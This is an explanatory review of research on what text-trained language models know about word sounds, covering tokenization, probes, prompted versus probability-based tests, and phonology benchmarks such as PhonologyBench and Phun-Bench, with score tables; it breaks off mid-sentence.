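# Testing what language models know about the sounds of words: prompts, probabilities and probes

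## How a model that reads only text can learn about sounds

Phonology covers which sounds contrast in a language, how they combine and how they change in context. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from written text, and many have never been trained on recordings of speech. They can still produce rhymes, count syllables with some success, and write "an hour" but "a house". Researchers are studying how much phonology these models learn, but they disagree about how to measure it.

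In *PhonologyBench*, Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng (2024) gave six models written instructions to write out the pronunciation of an English word, count the syllables in a sentence, or list five words that rhyme with a given one. The models did better than the researchers had expected from systems without speech data, but worse than humans. Goriely and Buttery (2025), in *BabyLM's First Words*, object that phonology in these prompts is "tested through metalinguistic judgment", meaning that the model has to make a statement about language instead of using it. They rely on Hu and Levy (2023), who argue in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* for reading a model's probabilities directly.

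The objection matters because a wrong answer can have more than one cause. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether "hour" begins with a vowel sound. It may not have learned the fact in training, or it may write "an hour" every time but be unable to use that pattern to answer the question.

### Sounds and how linguists write them

A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes words, so changing the first phoneme of "bat" can produce "pat". English letters match phonemes only loosely. In an example from Suvarna and colleagues, the "o" in "olive" and the "o" in "rose" stand for different vowels. Linguists therefore write pronunciation in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), where each symbol always stands for the same sound. "Brass" has five letters but four phonemes, written /bræs/, with slashes to show that the symbols stand for phonemes. Software often uses a plainer code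 called ARPAbet, in which "cat" becomes K AE T. The CMU Pronouncing Dictionary lists English words with their ARPAbet transcriptions. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (Liao and Shi, 2026) takes its correct answers from this dictionary.

A syllable is a stretch of speech with one vowel sound, with or without consonants around it, so "musical" has three. Liao and Shi define a perfect rhyme as two words that share the stressed vowel and every sound after it. By this definition, "night" and "kite" rhyme, but "cough" and "tough" don't. Pairs like these are useful for testing because a program that only matched the last few letters would get both wrong.

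Some languages also use pitch to distinguish words, a feature linguists call lexical tone. In Mandarin, the syllable spelled "bai" in pinyin, the standard romanisation, can mean "break apart" with a high level pitch (bāi), "white" with a rising pitch (bái), "put" with a pitch that falls and then rises (bǎi), and "bow" with a falling pitch (bài). *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (Ji, Hu and Hu, 2026), the source of these four examples, tests tone separately from the syllable's consonants and vowels.

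The sound of a word can also determine the form of a neighbouring word. The English indefinite article has two forms, "a" and "an", which linguists call allomorphs, or variants of a single grammatical element. Speakers choose between them based on the next word's sound rather than its spelling. They say "a university" because the word begins with the consonant /j/, the sound at the start of "yes", and "an hour" because the "h" is silent. They do the same with words they have never met, which is a good reason to think they follow a pattern rather than memorising the article for each noun.

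### What the model receives

A language model computes probabilities for what comes next in a text. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example "So long and thanks for". The model in its diagram gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. During training, the model makes such predictions over an enormous body of text, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually came next more probable. To generate text, the program picks a word using these probabilities, adds it to the context and predicts again.

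Answering a question is the same operation. After "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" and a marker for the answer, "Charles" is a probable continuation, and then "Darwin". So an answer about the sound of "hour" and the article in front of "hour" both come out of next-word probabilities, but after very different contexts, and nothing guarantees that they agree. Researchers can also skip the question and multiply the predictions along a string to get the probability of the whole:

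$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The units $w_i$ are tokens, which are often whole words but may be only parts of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens before the model receives it. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, describe the common method, byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of adjacent units that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into one unit, and repeats. The tokenizer then divides new text by applying the same merges in order. Frequent words tend to become single tokens, while rare words tend to be split into several.

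The model receives each token as its number in a fixed vocabulary. That number selects a row from a large table, and the row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo, 2025) studies a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose embeddings each contain 2,048 numbers. The embedding then goes through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to *Transformers*, a later chapter of the same textbook. At each layer the model combines the token's list with information from the tokens before it to produce a new list, the hidden state. A last step converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The embedding of "hour" is the same in every sentence, but its hidden states depend on the words before it.

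In this process, the model receives "hour", "our" and "house" as three arbitrary numbers rather than as letters. Before training, their embeddings are no more related to one another than to the embedding of "Tuesday". The model has to learn from the way people use these words that "hour" shares its first three letters with "house" and its sound with "our".

Words that the tokenizer splits present another difficulty, because the splits are based on frequency and the pieces needn't match the syllables. Liao and Shi write that tokenization "never takes the sounds of words into account", and they find poorer phonological representations where tokens and syllables line up badly. Chinese script leaves out much of the pronunciation. Some characters contain a component that hints at the sound, but Ji and colleagues chose the language because its characters lack the systematic links between writing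 and sound that an alphabet provides.

### Where text gives sounds away

Regular spelling is an obvious source of information about sounds, since most English words that begin with the letter "b" begin with /b/. But a model can use it only if it has first worked out which letters its tokens contain. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, showed that models do this to a considerable extent. They trained classifiers to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contains a certain letter, for example whether "cat" contains an "a", and the classifiers did better on larger models. Sato and Sasano repeated the test with tokens matched for length, because longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. Their classifier was right 84.0 per cent of the time on GPT-J and 75.5 per cent on the smaller GPT-2, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

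Sato and Sasano then trained small models on normal and altered text to see where this information comes from. On normal text the classifier reached 66.7 per cent. When they replaced every letter at random, with a new choice at each occurrence, it still reached 58.2 per cent, even though no spelling was left to learn, because of the tokenizer. If its rules merge "b" and "c" early, a token that ends in "b" will seldom stand directly before one that begins with "c", and a model can learn that pattern from token order alone. With whole words as tokens, accuracy on the same scrambled text dropped to 50.0 per cent. In another version they gave each token its own fixed random string. Sentences kept their grammar, but related words such as "dreams" and "dreaming" no longer resembled each other except by chance, and accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. Much of what a model learns about spelling therefore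 seems to come from the tendency of words with related meanings to look alike.

It is less clear how directly embeddings store spelling. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that models can spell out single tokens, but that a linear classifier, the simplest kind, could not extract the characters from the tokens' embeddings.

Spelling is misleading for "hour", because most English words that begin with "h" are pronounced with an h sound. But dictionaries and language lessons state pronunciations outright, and many of them are online. Suvarna and colleagues found that models transcribed common words more accurately than rare ones, and suggest that pronunciations of common words are easier to find in the training text. *Phun-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, does not count knowledge that a model could have taken from an online dictionary as proof of what it calls phonological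 understanding.

Other texts depend on sounds without describing them. In rhymed verse the ends of paired lines sound alike, so a model will predict the last word of a line better if it has grouped "night" with "kite". A pun on "hour" and "our" works only because the two words sound the same, or nearly so. But a model can memorise wordplay without learning which words sound alike. Chinese internet users often replace one character with another that has the same sound, and Ji and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models had memorised the popular substitutions but did much worse on rare or carefully controlled items.

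The choice between "a" and "an" also gives a model evidence about sound. Each "an hour" in the training text is a small piece of evidence that "hour" belongs with "apple" and not with "house". Such evidence is very common in English prose, even in text that never mentions sound. But a model could learn from it which nouns take "an" without learning which vowel "hour" begins with, how many syllables it has, or what it rhymes with.

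Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, draw a conclusion from this that bears on the dispute over prompts. On their account, people use the same mental record of how "hour" sounds when they say "an hour" and when they explain that the "h" is silent, but a model may have no such shared record. It can learn to use "an" from the words that follow it in text, and learn to explain the silent "h" from texts about pronunciation, but it may never connect the two.

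### One fact, four measurements

A researcher can test whether a model has learned that "hour" begins with a vowel sound by asking it. Kim and Lee put a noun after "the", so that the article doesn't reveal the answer, and ask for a yes or no on whether the noun begins with a vowel sound in English pronunciation. This is a prompted test, which measures the model's answer to a direct question about a sound.

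The researcher can also skip the question and compare two strings that differ only in the article, such as "We waited for an hour" and "We waited for a hour", which linguists call a minimal pair. This likelihood test shows which form the model makes more probable in ordinary text. By the formula above, the difference depends on two probabilities: that of "an" against "a" after "We waited for", and that of "hour" after each article. Only the second depends on the noun, because the model predicts the article before the noun appears, when many other nouns could follow. A preference for "an hour" is also weak evidence of a general pattern, because the phrase is so common that a model could have memorised it. Invented words avoid this problem because no text contains them.

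A third approach examines the model's internal numbers, its embeddings or hidden states. The researcher collects these for many words, trains a simple classifier to separate words that begin with a vowel sound from those that don't, and then applies it to "hour". This classifier, called a linear probe, tests whether the property can be recovered from the numbers. The choice of training words matters because a probe trained on a random sample could succeed by detecting first letters. Kim and Lee trained theirs only on words like "apple" and "banana", where letter and sound agree, and tested it on words where they conflict, including "hour", "honor", "heir", "one" and "university". It sorted nearly all of them correctly in each of three models. However, Kim and Lee labeled words by whether "a" or "an" precedes them in Wikipedia, not by recorded pronunciations, so strictly the probe detects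 whether "hour" belongs with the words that take "an". In English that is almost the same as beginning with a vowel sound, but a model could represent which article a word takes without representing anything else about its pronunciation.

Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they change that part of the representation and observe whether the model's output changes. For example, they can shift the embedding of "hour" towards those of "banana" and "city", along the direction the probe identified, and check whether "a hour" becomes more probable than "an hour". Kim and Lee ran this experiment on invented tokens, which the models had never seen after "a" or "an". As they moved a token's embedding from the consonant side to the vowel side, the models went from strongly preferring "a" to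 preferring "an".

They then asked the same models the yes-or-no question about the opening sound, using the same invented tokens and shifts. The answers changed much less, and not consistently in the right direction. In these models, whatever selects the article has little influence on their answers about the sound.

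## How a prompted phonology test works and what its score contains

Kim and Lee asked their models for a yes or a no, but most prompted phonology tests require a longer answer, such as a transcription or a list of rhymes. A program compares each answer with a reference, and the score is the share of answers that match. Researchers often cite or reuse PhonologyBench, and its three tasks show how much such a score depends on factors other than phonology.

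### The three tasks of PhonologyBench

For the transcription task, Suvarna and colleagues took English words with American pronunciations from a 2021 competition in predicting pronunciation from spelling. About a third are frequent words and the rest are rarer. In the prompt, the researchers first told the model that it was an expert in American English phonology and had to turn letters into phonemes, or answer "NONE" if it couldn't. They then gave the instruction "Generate the phoneme for the grapheme", followed by the word. They counted an answer as correct only if its whole sequence of phonemes matched the reference.

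Claude 3 Sonnet, the best of the six models, got 52.7 per cent of the frequent words right. A dedicated tool, which looks words up in a pronouncing dictionary and predicts the missing ones with a neural network, got 62.4 per cent. The dictionary is unlikely to be wrong about more than a third of common English words, so the tool probably lost many of its marks because the dictionary uses slightly different notation from the answer key or lists another accepted pronunciation. The models would have lost marks in the same way, so Claude 3 Sonnet's score probably understates how many of these pronunciations it had learned.

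The sentences for syllable counting come from romance novels and from short stories on Reddit. The prompt contains a definition of a syllable and an instruction to count the syllables in the sentence. Only the exact total is marked correct. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 55.3 per cent and GPT-4 scored 23.3. The three open models scored below 7 per cent, less than the 12.1 per cent that the researchers got by counting vowel letters.

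One human annotator, with an engineering education and a working knowledge of English, scored 90 per cent, about 35 points above the best model. The gap in the abstract is 45 per cent, which doesn't match the table of results. The human score is rough because it measures how often one person agreed with the dictionary-based tool that produced the reference totals, and because the published percentages would fit a sample as small as 30 sentences.

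In the rhyme task, the model has to "Give 5 words that rhyme with" a given word. Each word's score is the share of the five answers that appear on its list in an online rhyming dictionary. The lists average about 1,200 rhymes, including near rhymes. GPT-4 scored highest among the models, with 69.1 per cent on common words and 46.1 per cent on rare ones, while two native speakers scored 86.4 and 60.4 per cent respectively. The speakers may have lost points because they didn't know how to pronounce some of the rare words, or because they gave good rhymes that the dictionary lacks. The researchers say they can't be certain the lists are complete.

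*P-CoT* (2025), a later study of prompting methods, reports that the benchmark has 3,126 words to transcribe, 993 sentences, and 309 words to rhyme. The table below gives the original scores in per cent. All six models were available by early 2024, so the scores do not cover newer models.

| | Transcription, frequent words | Transcription, rarer words | Syllable counts | Rhymes, common words | Rhymes, rare words |
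|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 52.7 | 40.2 | 55.3 | 62.4 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 | 51.9 | 38.1 | 23.3 | 69.1 | 46.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.6 | 34.4 | 19.6 | 66.5 | 42.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 38.4 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 18.0 | 12.6 | 6.9 | 32.4 | 15.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.3 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 25.1 | 8.3 |
| Dedicated tool | 62.4 | 52.8 | – | – | – |
| Human annotators | – | – | 90.0 | 86.4 | 60.4 |

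### What has to go right in one answer

One sentence in the counting task is "She meets him randomly in the woods at his family's cabin", and the reference total is 16. To get the mark, a model has to do roughly the following:

1. work out from the prompt that it must give one total for the whole sentence;
2. recover the pronunciation of each of the eleven words;
3. count the vowel sounds in each word;
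4. add up the eleven numbers without skipping or repeating any;
5. state the total so that the marking program can find it.

Only the second and third steps depend on phonology. Suvarna and colleagues print an answer from Llama 2 that shows how little we can learn about them from the final mark. Counting word by word, the model gave "meets", "woods" and "family's" two syllables each and "cabin" one. The counts for "meets", "woods" and "cabin" are wrong. Many people say "family's" with two syllables, though the reference has three. These differences cancel out, so the model's counts add up to 16, the correct total. But it then answered 11, the number of words in the sentence, and lost the mark because of the addition rather than its mistakes about sounds.

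A model that had every word right could lose the mark in the same place. The risk is greater if it gives the total immediately, because it must then recover eleven pronunciations and add up the counts in a single pass through its layers. A model that first writes out a count for each word can add numbers that are already in its context. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet did this for the "cabin" sentence, and both reached 16. Mistral 7B gave only the number 12. For another sentence it gave only the number 10, which was correct but could easily be luck, since the model gets just 6.8 per cent of the items right.

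Marking whole sentences also magnifies small differences between models. Suppose that a model counts each word correctly with probability $p$, that its errors are independent and don't cancel, and that it never makes a mistake in the addition. For a sentence of $n$ words, the probability of a correct total is then

$$P(\text{correct total}) = p^{\,n}$$

A model that counts syllables correctly in 99 per cent of words would get the total right for 90 per cent of eleven-word sentences. At 95 per cent of words, it would get only 57 per cent of the totals right. These figures are close to the scores of the human annotator and Claude 3 Sonnet respectively, so a difference of four points per word could account for a gap of about 35 points per sentence. Real errors are less regular than this, as Llama 2's answer shows, but Claude 3 Sonnet's score of 55.3 per cent is not evidence that it had learned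 the syllables of only half its words.

The comparison between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet supports the same conclusion. They transcribed frequent words about equally well, scoring 51.9 and 52.7 per cent, yet Claude 3 Sonnet got more than twice as many syllable counts right. If knowledge of pronunciation mainly limited both scores, the two models should have been close on both tasks. GPT-4 probably lost many of its marks on the syllable task through errors in counting or addition.

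Transcription doesn't require a sum, but other steps can fail. The model must understand that "the phoneme for the grapheme" means a transcription of the whole word. It must then choose an accent, an alphabet and a level of detail, and get every symbol right. The published general prompt doesn't name an alphabet, although the sample questions ask for IPA. A model that answered B R AE S for "brass" would get no mark despite having the right pronunciation. The same could happen with /bɹæs/, which uses the stricter IPA symbol for the English "r", unless the marking program treats ɹ and r as equal. For "oath", Mistral 7B wrote /oːθ/ where the reference has /oʊθ/. The consonant is right and the vowel is close, but under exact matching the answer scores no higher than a random string.

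Sometimes the model must also work out what the intended word is. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Phonemizing User-Generated Text*, tested transcription on internet spellings such as "idk", which a reader has to expand to "I don't know" before pronouncing it. One dedicated transcription model got 10.5 per cent of phonemes wrong on standard English words and 46.6 per cent on the non-standard ones. Much of the extra error comes from failing to recover the intended words. For example, a model that reads "imo" letter by letter may give each letter its correct sound but miss "in my opinion". Leading chat models also did worse on non-standard spellings than on standard ones.

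### Do split words cause the errors?

Suvarna and colleagues suspected that tokenization caused some of the transcription errors. They ran the frequent words through OpenAI's tokenizer, which kept about 30 per cent of them whole and split the rest. GPT-4 transcribed 58.0 per cent of the whole words correctly and 49.2 per cent of the split ones. All the other models also did better on the whole words.

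This shows that the words OpenAI's tokenizer splits are harder to transcribe, but the splitting may not be the reason. Tokenizers tend to keep the most frequent words whole, and these words are often short, so they have fewer phonemes to get wrong. Their transcriptions are probably also easier to find online. Using only frequent words reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because some frequent words are still much more common than others.

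The researchers also used OpenAI's tokenizer to divide the words for all six models, though only two of the six are OpenAI's. If splitting were the whole explanation, the difference should be largest in those two, but it was largest in Claude 3 Sonnet, at 17.5 points, compared with 8.8 for GPT-4. Tokenization may still play a part, because different tokenizers treat many words alike, and the probes of Liao and Shi give separate evidence that it does. A convincing version of this test would match the words for length and frequency and divide them with each model's own tokenizer.

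### Right answers without the knowledge

High scores can mislead too. When the word was "submitted", GPT-4 offered "admitted", "committed", "permitted", "omitted" and "transmitted". These are good rhymes, but they all end in "mitted", so a program that matched spellings could also have found them. To rule this out, Liao and Shi use only rhyming pairs that differ in their last three letters.

*Phun-Bench* tries to exclude two other shortcuts: memorised answers and help from a word's meaning. It first tests plain recall, using 5,345 Chinese characters that have only one pronunciation each. GPT-4o gave the correct pinyin for 100 per cent of the most common characters, 99.0 per cent of the less common and 74.8 per cent of the rare ones. Three Chinese undergraduates, all native speakers, scored lower, at 98, 72 and 46 per cent.

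The next four tasks should require more than recall. In homophone recall, the researchers replaced every character in well-known four-character idioms with another that sounds the same. The idiom 身临其境 (shēn lín qí jìng), roughly "to be there in person", became 呻鳞骑竟, a meaningless string whose first two characters mean "groan" and "fish scale". Such a string is very unlikely to appear in any training text. The model had to name the original idiom. People can hear the idiom when they read the string aloud, and human participants identified nearly all of the idioms.

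In the second task, the model has to find the pun in a sentence and then supply the word behind it. In one example, the Chinese phrase for a round red seal sounds exactly like Zhu Yuanzhang, the name of the founder of the Ming dynasty. Finding the pun mostly requires noticing a phrase that makes odd sense, and every model in the detailed results did so at least 90 per cent of the time. Supplying the other word requires knowing how it sounds, and GPT-4o scored 71.2 per cent on this step, compared with 97.6 per cent on finding the pun. The sentences came from an existing collection, so memory may have helped with some of them.

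In the rhyming task, the model receives a line from a song and must write a new sentence that rhymes with it on the last syllable or the last two, without reusing the original ending. The task includes two-syllable rhymes because models could have memorised many single-syllable ones. The results below are percentages of correct answers. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer.

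| | Pinyin of common characters | Homophone recall | Word behind the pun | Single rhyme | Double rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.8 | 35.1 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 61.8 | 71.2 | 82.7 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 66.4 | 78.2 | 81.6 | 8.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 98.0 | 80.7 | 57.4 | 83.0 | 43.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 97.7 | 81.3 | 97.0 | 84.8 |

The first column suggests that these models knew Mandarin pronunciation almost completely, but the rest of the table shows that they often couldn't apply that knowledge. A further experiment on the idioms shows that they could score low despite having the knowledge they needed. The researchers split homophone recall into two questions, one from the altered characters to pinyin and one from the pinyin to the idiom. GPT-4o got 99.6 per cent of the first and 94.6 per cent of the second. Multiplying these suggests that it could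 solve about 94 per cent of the items in two steps, yet it solved only 61.8 per cent when asked directly. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-72B are 91 and 35.1 per cent.

*Phun-Bench* explains this by the fact that text often puts a character next to its pinyin but hardly ever next to a randomly chosen homophone. A model therefore learns to get from characters to pinyin and from pinyin to words, but learns few direct links between words that sound alike. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning fits this account. In the printed examples, the model converts the characters to pinyin and then searches for an idiom with that pinyin.

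In the fourth task, the model picks which of four words sounds most like a given word, so guessing would score 25 per cent. With reasoning switched on, the largest Qwen3 model scored 99 per cent when the right answer differed from the given word only in one tone, but 45 per cent when it differed in an initial consonant, as tānwèi ("stall") and dānwèi ("unit") do. Syllables that differ only in tone have the same letters in pinyin, so one would expect this gap if the model compares strings of letters.

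Comparing letters also leads models to misjudge sounds. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes treated qù and gǔ as rhymes because both are spelled with "u" in pinyin, although the letter stands for a different vowel in each. The reasoning models' other main error in the double-rhyme task was picking the wrong character as the last or next to last, which is unrelated to sound.

So even a test designed around phonology includes steps that are not phonological, and these affect people as well as models. When the researchers printed the similarity questions in pinyin instead of characters, the models generally improved, but the human participants did so much worse that the researchers left those results out of the comparison. The participants were native speakers who knew how the words sound but found the pinyin hard to read.

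### Invented words

Another way to exclude memorised answers is to use invented words. In the classic "wug test", a child hears about one wug and has to say what two of them are called. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, gave six models a written version in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek, with 30 invented nouns per language. In one English item, a "sottle" appears in a garden, another joins it, and the model has to fill in the plural.

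The five chat models did about as well overall as 160 human participants. In English, Mistral's chatbot got every plural right, while people averaged 84.8 per cent. BERT, an older model that fills in blanks and was not trained to follow instructions, scored near zero. The models' wrong answers include "tree" as the plural of "watellite". Such answers probably came from BERT, and they show a model filling the blank with a plausible word, so they don't measure whether it had learned to form plurals.

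These results are weak evidence about phonology. English speakers pronounce the plural ending as /s/ in "cats" and /z/ in "dogs", but write "s" in both, so a correct written answer doesn't show which sound a model would choose. Pantelidou and colleagues also made their test words by changing the first consonant of real words, so a model can treat "rospital" like "hospital". Misspellings also counted as errors, so "lutys" was wrong and "luties" was right, though the two would sound the same.

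### Scores in 2026

The newest results show that leading models have become very good at transcription, but they come from other tests in other languages, so they don't directly measure progress since PhonologyBench. Koriyama (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion*, had more than 30 models convert 3,000 Japanese sentences into kana, a script whose signs match sounds almost one to one. Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.52 per cent of the characters wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.53 per cent, compared with 1.03 per cent for the best dedicated tool. In 2024 the dedicated English tool was ahead of every model.

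Koriyama posed the task in two ways, and the choice made a large difference for some models. In the first, the model only divided the sentence into words and gave a reading for each, and a program then applied the regular pronunciation rules, such as pronouncing a common Japanese particle "wa" although it is written "ha". In the second, the model had to apply these rules itself and write out the finished pronunciation. The error rate of Kimi K2.5, a large open model, rose from 1.35 per cent with the first method to 4.91 per cent with the second. GPT-5.2's fell from 1.64 to 1.05 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did slightly better without the program. Dividing the sentence had led to mistakes with number expressions, such as reading "two people" as ni-nin instead of futari.

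*ALBA* (Vieira, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tests broader knowledge of sounds with 100 questions on the phonetics and phonology of European Portuguese, including transcription, types of rhyme and the metre of verse. The leading models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 86.3 and 84.8 out of 100, while the best small open model scored 41.0. The marking is less strict than exact matching, but also less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated every answer from 1 to 5, including its own, and in tests its ratings differed from those of human experts by about half a point.

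Syllables and stress remain harder. *PACUTE* (Montalan, Africa and colleagues, 2026) tested both in Filipino, where everyday spelling leaves out the accents that separate búhay ("life") from buháy ("alive"). GPT-5.5 got 83.0 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 82.5, against 96.7 for native speakers. Smaller commercial models did much worse, with 46.0 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. Trouble with letters can't explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and native speakers, because the model got 100 per cent on tasks such as inserting and swapping characters.

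Writing to a fixed pattern of sounds seems to be easier than analysing one. A Japanese haiku has lines of five, seven and five morae, units of sound about as long as a short syllable. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), all the haiku from Gemini 2.5 and 91.7 per cent of those from GPT-5 had this pattern and the seasonal word that tradition requires. The samples may have been tiny, since eleven of twelve poems would give 91.7 per cent.

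*Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) compares Claude, GPT and a third model with a dedicated rhyme-finding program at finding rhymes in existing poems in seven languages. The program did better than the models in every language. Some of the models' errors came from misjudging the form of the poem. In a ballad, often only the second and fourth lines of a verse rhyme. A model that mistook the verse for two couplets marked neighbouring lines as rhymes even though they sounded nothing alike.

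## Why an answer to a question may not show what a model has learned

Errors in arithmetic, an unexpected notation or a misread verse form can all cost a model marks in a test of phonology. In 2023, a year before PhonologyBench appeared, Hu and Levy raised the same worry about prompted tests of language in general. Their argument has four steps:

1. To pass a prompted test of a pattern in language, a model must have learned the pattern. It must also understand the question, apply the pattern to the words quoted in it, and give the result as an answer.
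2. A model may have learned the pattern without being able to do the rest.
3. Such a model fails the test.
4. So a failed test doesn't show that the model hasn't learned the pattern.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) supports this step with a thought experiment about a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". The model would have learned as much about sentence structure as any other, but it couldn't answer a question about whether a sentence is grammatical. Similarly, a model that had never seen the word "syllable" couldn't answer a question about how many syllables a word has, however much it had learned about syllables.

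The argument affects low scores much more than high ones. Suppose that each question has two possible answers. The model has learned the relevant fact for a share $k$ of the items, can report a share $r$ of the facts it has learned, and guesses on everything else. Its expected score is

$$\text{score} = kr + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - kr) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}kr$$

A score of 60 per cent means $kr = 0.2$. The model may have learned only a fifth of the facts and be able to report all of that fifth, or it may have learned every fact but can report only one in five. A score of 95 per cent means $kr = 0.9$, so the model must have learned at least 90 per cent of the facts. This conclusion holds only if the model had no shortcut to the right answers, such as matching the last letters of two rhyming words.

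Hu and Levy write that negative results from prompted tests "cannot be taken as conclusive", and they recommend prompting for open-ended tasks and for questions that are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities. They don't conclude that prompted tests are invalid as evidence of what a model has learned, though their paper's title could be read that way. That conclusion would also require that a model's answers have no dependable relation to what it has learned. Their own data count against this, because the answers and the probabilities were highly correlated for some tasks and prompts.

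### What Hu and Levy measured

Their main example is a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". The verb must be "are" to agree with "keys", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. In a direct test, a researcher gives the model these five words and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. In a prompted test, the researcher quotes the same words, asks "What word is most likely to come next?" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" at the start of the answer.

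A model that answered the question perfectly would give the same probabilities in both places, but nothing guarantees this. In an invented example, a model gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" 0.05 directly after "cabinet". After the question, most of the probability goes to openings such as "The" or a quotation mark, leaving 0.02 for "are" and 0.03 for "is". This model would pass the direct test and fail the prompted one, even though it is more likely to write "are" than "is" when it continues the sentence itself.

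Hu and Levy compared the two methods in four experiments:

| Experiment | Items | Direct measurement | Prompted question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple sentences, 222 news items | Probability of the true last word | Which word comes next? |
| Word comparison | 395 pairs | "The archer released the arrow" against "interview" | Which of these two words is likelier to come next? |
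| Sentence judgment | 735 pairs | "Every child has studied" against "Every child have studied" | Is this a good sentence? (asked of each sentence separately) |
| Sentence comparison | The same 735 pairs | As above | Which of these two sentences is better? |

Each experiment had three prompts: a simple question, an instruction that begins by telling the model it is a helpful writing assistant, and a more complex question with more text between the quoted words and the answer. The news items came from March 2023, after the models' training, so that the models could not have memorised the sentences.

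Three of the six models were versions of Google's Flan-T5, with between 80 million and 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The other three, from OpenAI, were a GPT-3 model trained only to predict text and two GPT-3.5 models also trained to follow instructions. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models.

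Even for the prompts, they measured probabilities instead of having the model write an answer, so badly formatted answers can't explain the results. After a yes-or-no question, for example, they compared the probability of "Yes" with that of "No". The score was the log probability of the true last word in the first experiment and accuracy in the others. When the model judged sentences separately, they averaged the share of good sentences that got a "Yes" and the share of bad ones that got a "No". They also checked whether the two methods agreed on individual items by correlating the strength of the model's preference under each prompt with its strength under the direct method.

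The two methods gave different results, and the direct method nearly always scored best. In word prediction, though, the smallest Flan-T5 did best with the instruction. The complex question worked fairly well for the largest Flan-T5 in word prediction and for the GPT-3.5 models in word comparison. Every model that did better than chance on the sentence prompts improved when given both sentences at once. The correlation between the methods weakened as the task became less like predicting the next word and the prompt became less like a plain sentence.

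The experiment on separate sentence judgments probably exaggerates the direct method's advantage. The direct method only had to rank two sentences, while the prompted model had to answer "Yes" to one and "No" to the other. A model that leans towards "Yes" for every sentence, but more strongly for the good ones, would score 50 per cent when prompted, even though the strength of its leaning would rank every pair correctly. The sentence comparison is fairer because both methods choose between the same two sentences, and the direct method generally did better there too.

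That result did not hold in a smaller test in Mandarin. On sentence comparison, the newer GPT-3.5 model scored about 60 per cent by the direct method and 80 per cent with each prompt. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may give poor probabilities for a Chinese sentence on its own, and that the Chinese text of the prompt may help. If so, probabilities can also understate what a model has learned.

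These results are for models from early 2023 or before, tested without worked examples in the prompt. The experiments cover word prediction, plausibility and syntax (the way words combine into sentences), but not phonology.

### Larger and newer models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, examined which models' results suffer most from prompting. They borrowed the idea of task demands from research on children, who may fail a test because they misunderstand the question or can't hold enough in memory. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say it.

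Hu and Frank distinguish task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while turning the sum into a story adds a task demand, because following a story has little to do with arithmetic. Rare words likewise make a syllable test more difficult, while adding up eleven counts is a task demand. In Hu and Frank's experiments on word prediction and grammar, the gap between prompted and direct scores was smaller in larger models and shrank with training. A wrong answer from a small model is therefore especially weak evidence that the model hasn't learned what the question tests.

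In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models on 1,048 pairs of English sentences. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when judged by the probabilities they assigned to the sentences, while larger ones did better when prompted.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) found the same reversal in some newer models, with a task closer to phonology. In speech, stress can change what a sentence means. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is false if she also gave the teacher a pen, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" may still be true. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs like this, each with a context that fits only one of the two sentences, and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. He tested 17 models from the Gemma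 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families.

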